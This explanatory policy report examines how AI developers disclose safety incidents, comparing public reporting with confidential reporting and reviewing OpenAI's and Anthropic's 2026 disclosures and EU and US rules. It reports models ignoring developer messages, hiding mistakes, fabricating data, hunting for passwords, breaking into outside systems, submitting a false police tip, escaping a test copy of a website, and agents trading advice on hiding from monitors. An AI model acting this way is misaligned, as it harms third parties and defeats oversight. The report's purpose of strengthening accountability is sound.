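On 16 September OpenAI published the framework it had promised after the wiki story, along with six new incident reports. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, describe how it works. Any employee may flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks:

| Track | When OpenAI publishes |
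|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases that involve third parties | Later than the other two |

OpenAI may publish a short notice before it finishes investigating. It may also withhold details because of security, legal obligations or responsible disclosure, for instance to give the owner of a vulnerable system time to fix it. Under the framework, staff who are unsure whether an incident matters should lean towards publishing. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose an incident can take the matter to senior leadership.

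The reports describe what a model did and what it was working on, and some give a date or a count. An unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore messages from developers, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Models in training tried to hide their mistakes and made up missing data. Another model searched for other people's exposed passwords for online services, and invented earnings figures when it couldn't get the real ones. Models also uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, used an internal service as a message board, and shared a workbook through public websites despite instructions to use only local files. The earliest of these events happened in October 2025, and OpenAI published it eleven months later.

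The framework is an improvement on having no procedure, because it gives junior staff a way to raise a case and its short deadlines make cases harder to delay. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit standards. OpenAI hopes to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

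However, OpenAI's own people make the decisions, and the last appeal is to the company's leadership. In the wiki case, according to Reuters' sources, executives wanted silence. The two short deadlines are for the easier cases. The incident that prompted the framework would probably have gone on the slow track, because DseWiki belonged to a third party and working out what thousands of agents had done there would have taken some time.

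### What Anthropic found when it searched its records

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic found its incidents by searching its records of past tests. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, it disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations with no internet access, and Claude's instructions described them that way, but a configuration error connected Claude to the internet.

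Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent for the first search of about 141,000 test transcripts, partly because it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agent had missed a set of transcripts that included this case. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while collecting transcripts to give to METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four cases and no others as severe.

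Readers learn very little from a company's announcement of three incidents unless they also know how many records it searched and how, so it is useful for developers to publish those details. Anthropic's first count was wrong, and the error came to light because the company was preparing to show its records to someone else.

The terms of that outside review are also more generous than OpenAI's were. Anthropic agreed to let METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and let employees share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR still depends on Anthropic's consent, so Krueger's objection applies too, though less strongly.

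### The visa forms and the police tip

The wider search had found nothing else as serious as the four break-ins, but in late September Anthropic discovered several less serious incidents, which it published on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: running commands on someone else's server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting at data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact".

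In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending tips to the police. Claude submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as explaining that its instructions had ruled out logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms, and that Claude appeared to be producing sample text rather than trying to mislead anyone. The tip was marked as spam and never reached an investigator.

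Anthropic noticed the incident on 28 September. It told the police on 7 October, according to the police, or on 8 October, according to its own note. The public found out on 9 October.

Another model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the State Department's public website, according to a department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The department processed none of them. Anthropic informed the department on 8 October.

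### Three intervals

Philadelphia's police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Detecting an incident and reporting it can each take time, and there can be a further delay before the public learns of it. The table gives the dates for the main cases, all in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the developer told those affected | When the public learned |
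|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | From 24 May | Unknown, but weeks before September | Unknown | 4 September, from outsiders |
| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
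| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 or 8 October | 9 October |

Anthropic did not know about the police tip for 72 of the 83 days it took to become public. A duty to disclose could not have made any difference during those 72 days, but better monitoring might have. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

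Anthropic then took nine or ten days to tell the police, and said it told them as soon as its technical review was complete. It makes some sense to check the facts before calling a police department about a murder, but Anthropic could not know that the harm was small until it contacted the police, because only they could tell it whether anyone had acted on the tip. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection, before most of the investigation was done. A brief early warning to those affected takes little effort, and the company can send the details later.

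The public heard one or two days after the police. A delay like this is easy to defend when a website has a flaw that its owner needs time to fix, as some of the agencies' websites in Anthropic's report did. The delay over the wiki is harder to defend, because OpenAI's staff had apparently known for weeks before the company disclosed it, and nobody has identified a flaw that it was waiting for someone to fix.

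The date of a disclosure also doesn't show how much a company disclosed. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave fewer details than it otherwise would have. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) could report from Anthropic's account only that a model had sent forms to an undisclosed government website. A State Department official supplied the number of visa applications, and the police disclosed their own involvement. The White House, which Anthropic had briefed, responded by telling AI companies that they must now report incidents.

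Even so, Anthropic disclosed a false tip that nobody else had noticed and that the police might never have found in their spam. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, found the voluntary disclosure encouraging but thought it also showed the need for independent verification. By October the wiki story had made silence look riskier for every developer, so it is hard to know whether Anthropic would have published the same report a year earlier.

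## The case for publishing harms by default

When OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki and Anthropic disclosed its false police tip, each company decided for itself what the public should know. People who favour publication by default would let developers withhold information only for a good reason, such as when it would reveal a flaw that attackers could still exploit.

The basic argument for publishing harms by default is that people exposed to a risk are entitled to know about it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They write that "the debate about the harms of AI is happening in a data vacuum." They ask how often chatbots give wrong answers to people who feel ill, and answer "We don't know." They give the same answer when they ask how often AI search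 engines falsely accuse someone of sexual harassment.

Supporters also argue that people cannot check private reports that concern them. Partnership on AI wrote in 2026 that "private disclosures alone cannot foster the trust and accountability that public transparency enables". For example, SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's Public Records Act. Someone harmed in an incident therefore can't read the company's account of it and point out what is missing. Legislators also dropped from the bill a duty to publish risk assessments of models that developers use internally. The state instead receives confidential summaries, according to the California Assembly Privacy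 and Consumer Protection Committee.

A company could meet part of the entitlement by telling the affected people directly, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face. This works when there are few of them and the company knows who they are, but not when a chatbot affects the beliefs of millions of users. Partnership on AI describes a similar problem with the computer security practice of warning a product's maker before going public. If researchers discover how to make realistic fake video, there is no maker to warn, because the weakness is in human eyesight. For harms like these, more or less the whole public needs the warning.

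Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan after the wiki story that the group wants the law to require publication. The Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)* covers the thinking behind the project, which borrows tactics from animal rights watchdogs. Johnston thinks that transparency is crucial while technical solutions to AI safety have not been found, and that public pressure can influence companies much larger than their critics.

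### How publication could reduce harm

People would be entitled to the information even if nobody could act on it. But most supporters also expect publication to reduce harm, and several groups of people could use the information to do that.

| Who responds | What they might do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Change their behaviour | A programmer who reads that people learn less when AI writes their code asks for explanations instead |
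| Customers and investors | Press the company | A hospital asks how often a transcription tool makes things up before it renews the contract |
| Outside experts | Build defences | A website's security team looks for the methods OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face |
| Other developers | Check their own systems | Anthropic searches its old test records after reading about OpenAI's breach |
| Regulators | Investigate or write rules | The White House tells developers to report incidents after Anthropic discloses several |
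| The company's managers | Work on whatever they must publish again | A team that has to report its chatbot's rate of sycophantic answers every quarter tries to lower it |

The clearest recent benefit of public disclosure is that developers learned from one another. Matias and Zhang (2026) write in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's disclosure, developers quickly found similar incidents at other companies that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. Anthropic disclosed its first break-ins soon afterwards. A private message from OpenAI might have prompted the same search, but it would have reached only the companies OpenAI thought to tell.

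*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how quickly the US government acted after Anthropic's October disclosures. Within days, the White House's AI task force had put a senior defence official in charge of designing an incident-reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The agencies can hardly have written these in a week, so Anthropic's report may have added urgency without being the cause. Anthropic had also briefed the White House privately, which makes it harder to tell what publication itself achieved.

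Hoefer expects the benefits to grow as reports accumulate. A single strange event is easy to dismiss, but many reports together can show which safeguards keep failing. Evaluators could then test for behaviour that has actually occurred, and insurers would know better which precautions reduce risk. An insurer that charged careless developers more would give them a financial reason to improve.

Organisations may also be more candid about harms when they expect others to publish. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes an October test in which Trajectory Labs, an evaluation company, gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for benchmark answers that did not exist. They tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory redirected them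 to a copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and twice returned to the real one. Both organisations published accounts on the same day, and Trajectory admitted that its oversight had lapsed while a manager was on medical leave. Neely thinks each was candid because it knew the other would publish. That is plausible, but it is an interpretation of one case, and both organisations also had reputations to protect.

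All these routes work only if someone reads the disclosure and can act on it, and older industries have tested this far more thoroughly than the AI industry has.

### Impact statements in research papers

Machine-learning researchers had already tried a form of disclosure by default. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the field's leading conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both positive and negative. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and researchers doing very theoretical work could write that it was not applicable.

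Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, point out that the conference promised not to reject a paper solely because of its broader impact statement, but also said it might reject papers on ethical grounds. An author who had thought of a serious misuse therefore could not be sure that mentioning it was safe.

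*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 accepted papers. About 10% of the papers effectively opted out, with rates of 25% for papers on theory and 1% for those on social aspects of machine learning. Statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. They used synonyms of "positive" an average of 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude measure. The longest statement, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail.

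Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely. Efficiency came up in 30% of them, bias or fairness in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and work in 6%. Efficiency is mostly a technical virtue, and authors did not always connect it to any effect on people. Some authors wrote that their work had no negative effects. Only 24% of the statements indicated who might be responsible for dealing with a problem. Most authors seem to have written their statements at the end of the research, when it was too late to change the project. In a small survey that both studies cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on the statement.

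The requirement did get researchers to write about consequences they would otherwise have ignored. An earlier study had found that influential machine-learning papers hardly ever discussed harms. But authors gained nothing by doing the job well, and Ashurst and colleagues conclude that the process encouraged minimal effort. The experiment is also weak evidence of how a developer would handle harms it had already found, because most of these authors were predicting the effects of methods that nobody yet used.

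NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021. The organisers said authors wanted more guidance and more flexibility, and introduced a checklist that included whether the paper discussed potential negative societal impacts. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. Authors got an extra page to make up for this, but they could use it for something else.

The checklist is still in use, and its question now covers positive as well as negative impacts. Under the guidance, which *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) reproduces, authors who answer "No" should explain why. Two papers from November 2026 suggest that the explanation can be very thin. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answers "No" and explains that its introduction mentions a benefit and that it does not address any negative impacts. *COMPASS* (2026),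 which uses language models to set up optimisation problems, answers "No" and explains only that it has no dedicated discussion of impacts, which repeats the answer. Neither subject looks especially dangerous, but researchers working on dangerous subjects fill in the same checklist.

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) criticises NeurIPS for covering impacts in "a long and tedious checklist" that doesn't reach a paper's readers and makes ethics look like bureaucracy. It suggests that conferences collect ethics statements with the abstracts, a week before the deadline, so that authors don't write them as an afterthought. *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* (2023) reports that, at the time, the machine-learning conference ICLR and most venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics only invited authors to discuss ethical concerns, usually outside the page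 limit.

### Advice to researchers and developers

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) tried to fix the incentives. It makes six recommendations:

- Researchers should report what their work contributes and why they did it, its possible consequences, and how much computing power it used.
- They should also make discussion of consequences a normal part of research.
- Research leaders should review possible consequences early, while a project can still change.
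- They should commend staff who identify negative consequences.
- Conferences and journals should have reviewers assess how well a paper deals with its consequences.
- They should set up a separate process, with experts from several fields, to decide whether a paper is too risky to publish in full.

Partnership on AI wants conference reviewers to reward a thorough list of risks, and other people to judge the danger using more than the author's own account. It separates the two jobs because an author would have a reason to leave out the worst risks if the same reviewers used the list to decide whether to reject the paper. It also wants authors to put in effort in proportion to the advance. A paper with a small improvement to face recognition can cite an existing discussion of surveillance, but a breakthrough needs its own.

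Partnership on AI saw that its advice could backfire. A company might write at length about minor problems to distract readers from risks in its main business, and readers might assume that a long discussion of risks covers all of them. The recommendations are also voluntary, and a developer that publishes on its own website does not go through conference review.

In 2022 three developers of language models, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, jointly recommended principles for releasing them. These include documenting known weaknesses and vulnerabilities, and publicly disclosing lessons learned about safety and misuse. The recommendation was also voluntary, and it let each company decide which lessons to share and when. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the industry had no standard for disclosing misaligned behaviour. It was right that there was no agreed rule, but it had endorsed the general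 idea of disclosure four years earlier.

### Regular reports with counts

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more specific proposal, that AI companies publish regular transparency reports, as social media companies do. For each kind of harmful output, a company would define the harm, explain how it detects cases and report how often they occurred. It would also describe its safeguards and how it enforces its terms of use, and analyze how well each works. The duty would matter most for general-purpose chatbots and for systems in fields such as medicine, finance, law and hiring.

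The reports would cover people who use AI to hurt others, for example by making sexual deepfakes. They would also cover people who rely on wrong answers, such as a user who believes a chatbot's mistaken account of their state's divorce laws, and harmful output that nobody requested, such as the sexualised images that the avatar app Lensa made of some women who uploaded selfies. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI companies' reports are needed even more urgently than social media companies' reports, because chatbot conversations are private, while outsiders can see much of the harmful content on social media.

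A company could estimate how often a harm occurs by checking a random sample of conversations. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a sample of 100,000 should contain about 100 cases, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. Finding those cases is the expensive part. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that software could pick out the conversations about medicine, for example, and experts could then judge whether the advice was wrong. They concede that hiring experts and covering many languages and cultures costs money, but argue that companies now leave the public to bear the consequences of these harms.

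OpenAI's figures on users in distress and Anthropic's on disempowerment come close to what they asked for. But each covers a subject the company chose, and neither is a regular report on the full range of harms. CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of the 13 companies Stanford researchers studied regularly reported incidents.

Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad US requirement to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. SB 53 does require developers to publish transparency reports, but the requirements CalMatters lists do not include a count of harmful answers. The reports must give a model's intended uses, any restrictions on its use, how the company assesses and addresses catastrophic risk, and whether an independent third party reviewed that work.

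### The company that looks hardest

Publishing harms by default can penalize companies for measuring them honestly. Suppose two companies' chatbots each have 10,000 harmful conversations in a month. One company detects 90% of them and reports 9,000, and the other detects 30% and reports 3,000. Most readers would conclude that the second chatbot is safer. A third company that never looked could truthfully say that it knew of no cases. Once figures like these affect sales, a company can improve its reputation by making its chatbot safer or, at lower cost, by looking less carefully.

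Readers can also misunderstand an accurate figure. When OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of distress, Windows Central's headline called them "OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis", although the estimates did not count people ChatGPT had harmed. A developer that had never made such estimates could not have received that headline.

Supporters reply that patchy reporting causes the trouble, and that common definitions and reports from every developer would fix it. Partnership on AI, for example, calls standards "crucial" for environmental figures. If every company had to report on the same harms, a missing figure would look like a failure to measure rather than a sign of safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the standardised data needed to track progress on fairness, privacy and explainability do not exist.

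Definitions of incidents are more developed. The federal practices published in October define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. Hoefer notes that an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Developers could use this definition in public reports, although the practices only set up channels for reporting incidents to federal agencies.

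A shared definition of harm would not be enough to correct the comparison between the two chatbots, because the companies could still differ in how much harm they detect. Each would also have to test its detection system on the same set of expert-labelled conversations and publish the share of harmful ones it caught. Readers could then divide each company's reported figure by that share (9,000 by 0.9 and 3,000 by 0.3) and get 10,000 for both. The companies would also have to report false alarms, which this calculation ignores, and break the figures down by topic, because a chatbot that people use mostly for coding will look safer than one they confide in.

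Getting every company to take part is harder. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that once people recognise the benefits of transparency, secrecy will damage a company's reputation. So far, companies seem able to bear the damage. Among the six companies scored every year in Wan and colleagues' transparency index, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Narayanan and Kapoor propose legislation if reputational pressure fails, while Johnston proposes it from the start. The Institute for Law & AI similarly argues for compulsory incident reporting, because companies know far more about AI's risks than governments do and may be reluctant to disclose serious events. It adds that evidence from real incidents could settle some of the disagreements about how dangerous the technology is.

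Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts the value of broad mandates. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, he said that disclosure rules can backfire and yield information that isn't "all that useful". He would concentrate on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities. A narrower rule would be cheaper and easier to follow, but it would leave out wrong medical advice and emotional dependence, two of the harms ordinary users are most likely to encounter.

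Even requiring every developer to report harms would not cover what people do with models on their own computers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and propose that the companies hosting open models report instead, since they expected most people to use hosted versions. That expectation is less safe now. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer would have logs of such an attack, so Matias and Zhang call for incident reporting that is independent of the companies.

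## The case for reporting in confidence to governments and other developers

A developer's published account of a failure reaches everyone, including competitors, lawyers and anyone who wants to misuse the model. Supporters of confidential reporting would send the account only to those who can act on it, mainly government agencies and other developers. They expect developers to report more problems this way, and to report them earlier and more frankly. They also think some details are too dangerous to publish.

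*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out one of the fullest versions of this view. Developers would report incidents, near misses, test results and safeguards to government, to one another, and to independent experts who can keep the information secure. The proposal doesn't list the general public as a recipient. Some co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have to report.

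### Candour and near misses

According to Kolt and colleagues, a developer that reports problems may reveal trade secrets, damage its reputation or give evidence to people who want to sue it, while its competitors may take none of these risks. A legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may also lead some developers to test less rigorously. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly argued in May 2026 that the value of sharing information "erodes quickly" if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum's members would benefit from lenient rules, but the argument is still plausible, because outsiders rarely know about these problems and a company can choose not to mention them.

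Confidential reporting matters most for near misses, which are common and usually leave no victim to complain. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, but if the pattern is similar, a reporting system that collects only serious harms will miss most of the warnings.

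OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows how an early report might help. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. If OpenAI had told other developers then, they could have started checking their own tests before the breach. Publishing the same observation would have been much harder, since OpenAI's managers hadn't yet understood what it meant.

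### Information that is dangerous to publish

Some test results would help an attacker. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers report whether a model can identify the most hazardous and accessible biological agents or can explain how to obtain a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. If a developer published such a result with the prompts that produced it, readers would learn which model to use and what to ask.

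Software developers usually fix a flaw before they publish it. This works less well for AI models, because a developer that must wait for a complete fix may never publish. Wei and Heim note that AI safety failures are probabilistic and harder to fix in the model itself. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, may work again with slightly different wording after the developer has blocked the original. A developer also can't repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

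Confidential reports can leak too. A government database of the best ways to defeat every leading model's safeguards would be an obvious target for spies. Kolt and colleagues therefore want developers to give each recipient only part of the information. An incident report for other companies would describe the dangerous use but omit the model's design and training data, and evidence about weapons might go to only some of the government bodies involved.

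Still, most harms that ordinary users encounter are safe to disclose. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice or how many users depend on it emotionally. Even for security problems, a company can usually say what happened without explaining how to repeat it, as Anthropic did in its October report. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold prompts and methods, but rarely a reason to hide that an incident occurred.

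### How aviation does it

Supporters of confidential reporting often point to the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. The country's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), arranged for the space agency NASA to run the system. It works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or member of the cabin crew reports something unsafe to NASA. It may be the reporter's own mistake. NASA does not regulate airlines and cannot fine anyone.
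2. NASA staff read the report and remove the names and other details that could identify the people involved.
3. The FAA may not use the report to punish the reporter. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.
4. The FAA may learn of the same mistake in another way, such as from radar. It can then record a violation, but it waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days, among other conditions.
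5. NASA warns the industry about hazards that it finds in the reports, and publishes lessons and many of the anonymised reports.

Aviation's reporting system keeps the reporter's identity confidential but makes much of what the reporter said public, so it is not a precedent for secret reports to government.

The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, or over 40,000 a year on average. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard among voluntary systems run by a non-regulator. They credit its success to NASA's independence, the protection it gives people who report, and the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. Alongside this voluntary system, airlines must report certain accidents to the FAA, and a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates the causes of major ones.

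### Why voluntary reports cannot give rates

Two million reports can show that a type of mistake happens, and often why, but not how common it is. If reports of pilots misreading a new display double in a year, pilots may be misreading it twice as often, or they may be twice as likely to report their mistakes.

Voluntary reporting systems for hospitals can record far fewer adverse events than mandatory ones. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares two systems that covered New York. Between 1998 and 2003, the state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events. A voluntary national system, run by an organisation that accredits hospitals, collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The 63-to-1 ratio probably exaggerates the effect of making reports voluntary, because the national system asked only about deaths, permanent harm and severe temporary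 harm. But narrower definitions alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A federal health agency that also collects voluntary reports had only 103 registered providers, in a country with 6,129 hospitals. The agency warns against using its data to calculate how common adverse events are.

Car crash counts show a similar jump. Between 2016 and 2021, the US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems. In 2021 it ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, and it recorded 522 in less than two years. Some of the increase must come from counting every reported crash instead of only those the regulator chose to investigate, and more such cars were also on the road.

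A confidential system for AI could therefore be a good way to spread news of a new method agents use to escape a test environment. But it could be a poor way to measure how often chatbots encourage self-harm, so developers would have to measure that separately.

### Would it work for AI?

Railways copied the aviation system with much less success. NASA runs the railway version too, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies took part, according to Wei and Heim. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. An independent operator and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to take part.

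Wei and Heim give several reasons why AI might turn out more like rail than aviation. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Their products can cause harm in almost any industry, so reports would have to come from many more people. Labour unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. The FAA also works closely with airlines, and a similar relationship in AI could lead to regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees.

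Aviation relies on reports from individual pilots and mechanics, whereas most AI proposals rely on reports from companies. A pilot can report a mistake without asking the airline's lawyers. An AI reporting system modeled closely on aviation's would have let the OpenAI employees who reportedly knew about the German wiki tell someone outside the company directly.

Proposed reporting schemes for AI address some of these problems. To prevent free-riding, Kolt and colleagues propose sharing other developers' reports only with companies that contribute their own. Companies could also pay a deposit when they join and get it back in instalments as long as they report in good faith. Other developers would receive anonymised versions of sensitive reports, but suitably secure government bodies would see who sent them.

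The closest existing arrangement to confidential reporting is the March 2025 agreement between the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, detecting threats and improving safeguards. Because the members are competitors, the Forum also had to set up legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. That November, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how members had implemented and used the agreement were unclear. The Forum has since said that the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it described none of them. Withholding these details may be unavoidable for some threats, but it means outsiders have to rely on the Forum's own claim that confidential exchange works.

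Dixon and Frase propose combining several kinds of reporting. Companies would have to report certain incidents, anyone could volunteer information about others, and the public, journalists and watchdogs would have an easy way to report what they had seen. An independent board would investigate the most significant incidents. This seems better than relying on one channel, because each reveals problems the others miss. Compulsory reports make it possible to count serious events, while voluntary ones are better for near misses. Members of the public can report what a company has overlooked or concealed. Independent researchers, for example, exposed the posts on the German wiki.

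The public channel would also help with incidents that don't involve a leading developer's own tests. Matias and Zhang report that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that about half of the downloaded agents were meant to run in unconstrained environments.

### What the law requires

The table summarises the main rules in the European Union and the United States. The last column discusses whether each rule would have covered OpenAI's agents on the German wiki.

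| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | How fast | Does the public see it? | The German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk report serious incidents | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the code | No requirement to publish | OpenAI filed a report, but may not have had to |
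| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models report critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 | Almost certainly not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025 | Large frontier developers report safety incidents | State government | 72 hours | No requirement to publish individual reports | Not in force until 2027 |
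| Federal practices, October 2026 | Organisations that train or test advanced agents are asked to report control incidents and near misses | NIST, NSA and CISA | No binding deadline | Recommended | Fits the definition, but reporting is voluntary |
| White House demand, October 2026 | All AI companies report incidents involving their models | Federal government | Immediately | The White House told Anthropic to inform the public | Probably covered, but with no stated penalty |

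The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines according to the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It can send an initial report and add details later. This largely answers the Frontier Model Forum's complaint that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if the company is expected to have found the cause by then. Wei and Heim also suggest reporting severe incidents in stages.

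A deadline helps only if the incident counts as reportable. California's definition covers catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This last category is the closest fit for the agents on the wiki, which traded advice on hiding from human monitors. But according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, California officials said that even the Hugging Face breach, a break-in to another company's production systems, fell below the state's threshold. Posting messages on a website that anyone can edit would hardly have met it.

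The federal definition of a control incident is much wider, covering cases in which an agent oversteps its operator's limits without being instructed to. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) gives the example of an agent that starts unauthorised communications with people outside the company, which is close to what happened in the wiki case. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directs, for example through hidden instructions in a web page, because the agent is then following instructions.

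The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Under the guidance, developers should decide in advance which events count and how severe they are, run drills, and give outsiders a way to report incidents to them. Such a reporting channel would have been useful to the wiki's moderators, who were deleting the agents' pages in June.

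None of this is compulsory. The White House did say on 9 October that notifying the government was "not optional", but Curi and colleagues found that its statement did not explain how it would enforce this or what penalties companies would face. The government was also still working out how reporting should operate. In early November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the sharing of incident information among areas for future work. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's term for advanced AI.)

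Congress had not filled the gap. In mid-September, Merken and Scarcella described one bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as a model's attempts to evade human oversight. The bill could have covered the wiki, depending on its final wording. Senators were also considering a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could ask companies for evidence that they were taking precautions. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding what to report, when and how.

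### How wide a duty should be

GovAI wants compulsory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants developers to preserve specified data, and independent investigators to examine serious cases. It points out that several jurisdictions already had reporting rules in 2026, yet the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, companies that agents had broken into, government evaluators and the developers themselves. GovAI says this suggests important gaps in the rules.

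The Frontier Model Forum would keep near-miss reporting voluntary. It warns that a broad duty would produce so many reports that officials would struggle to find the important ones, and that companies would share less if joining a voluntary exchange could trigger a legal duty to report. Anthropic's search of its test records gives some idea of the possible volume. It picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access but only four serious break-ins. Nobody proposes reporting every such transcript to the government, but a vague definition of a near miss could leave developers unsure which events to report.

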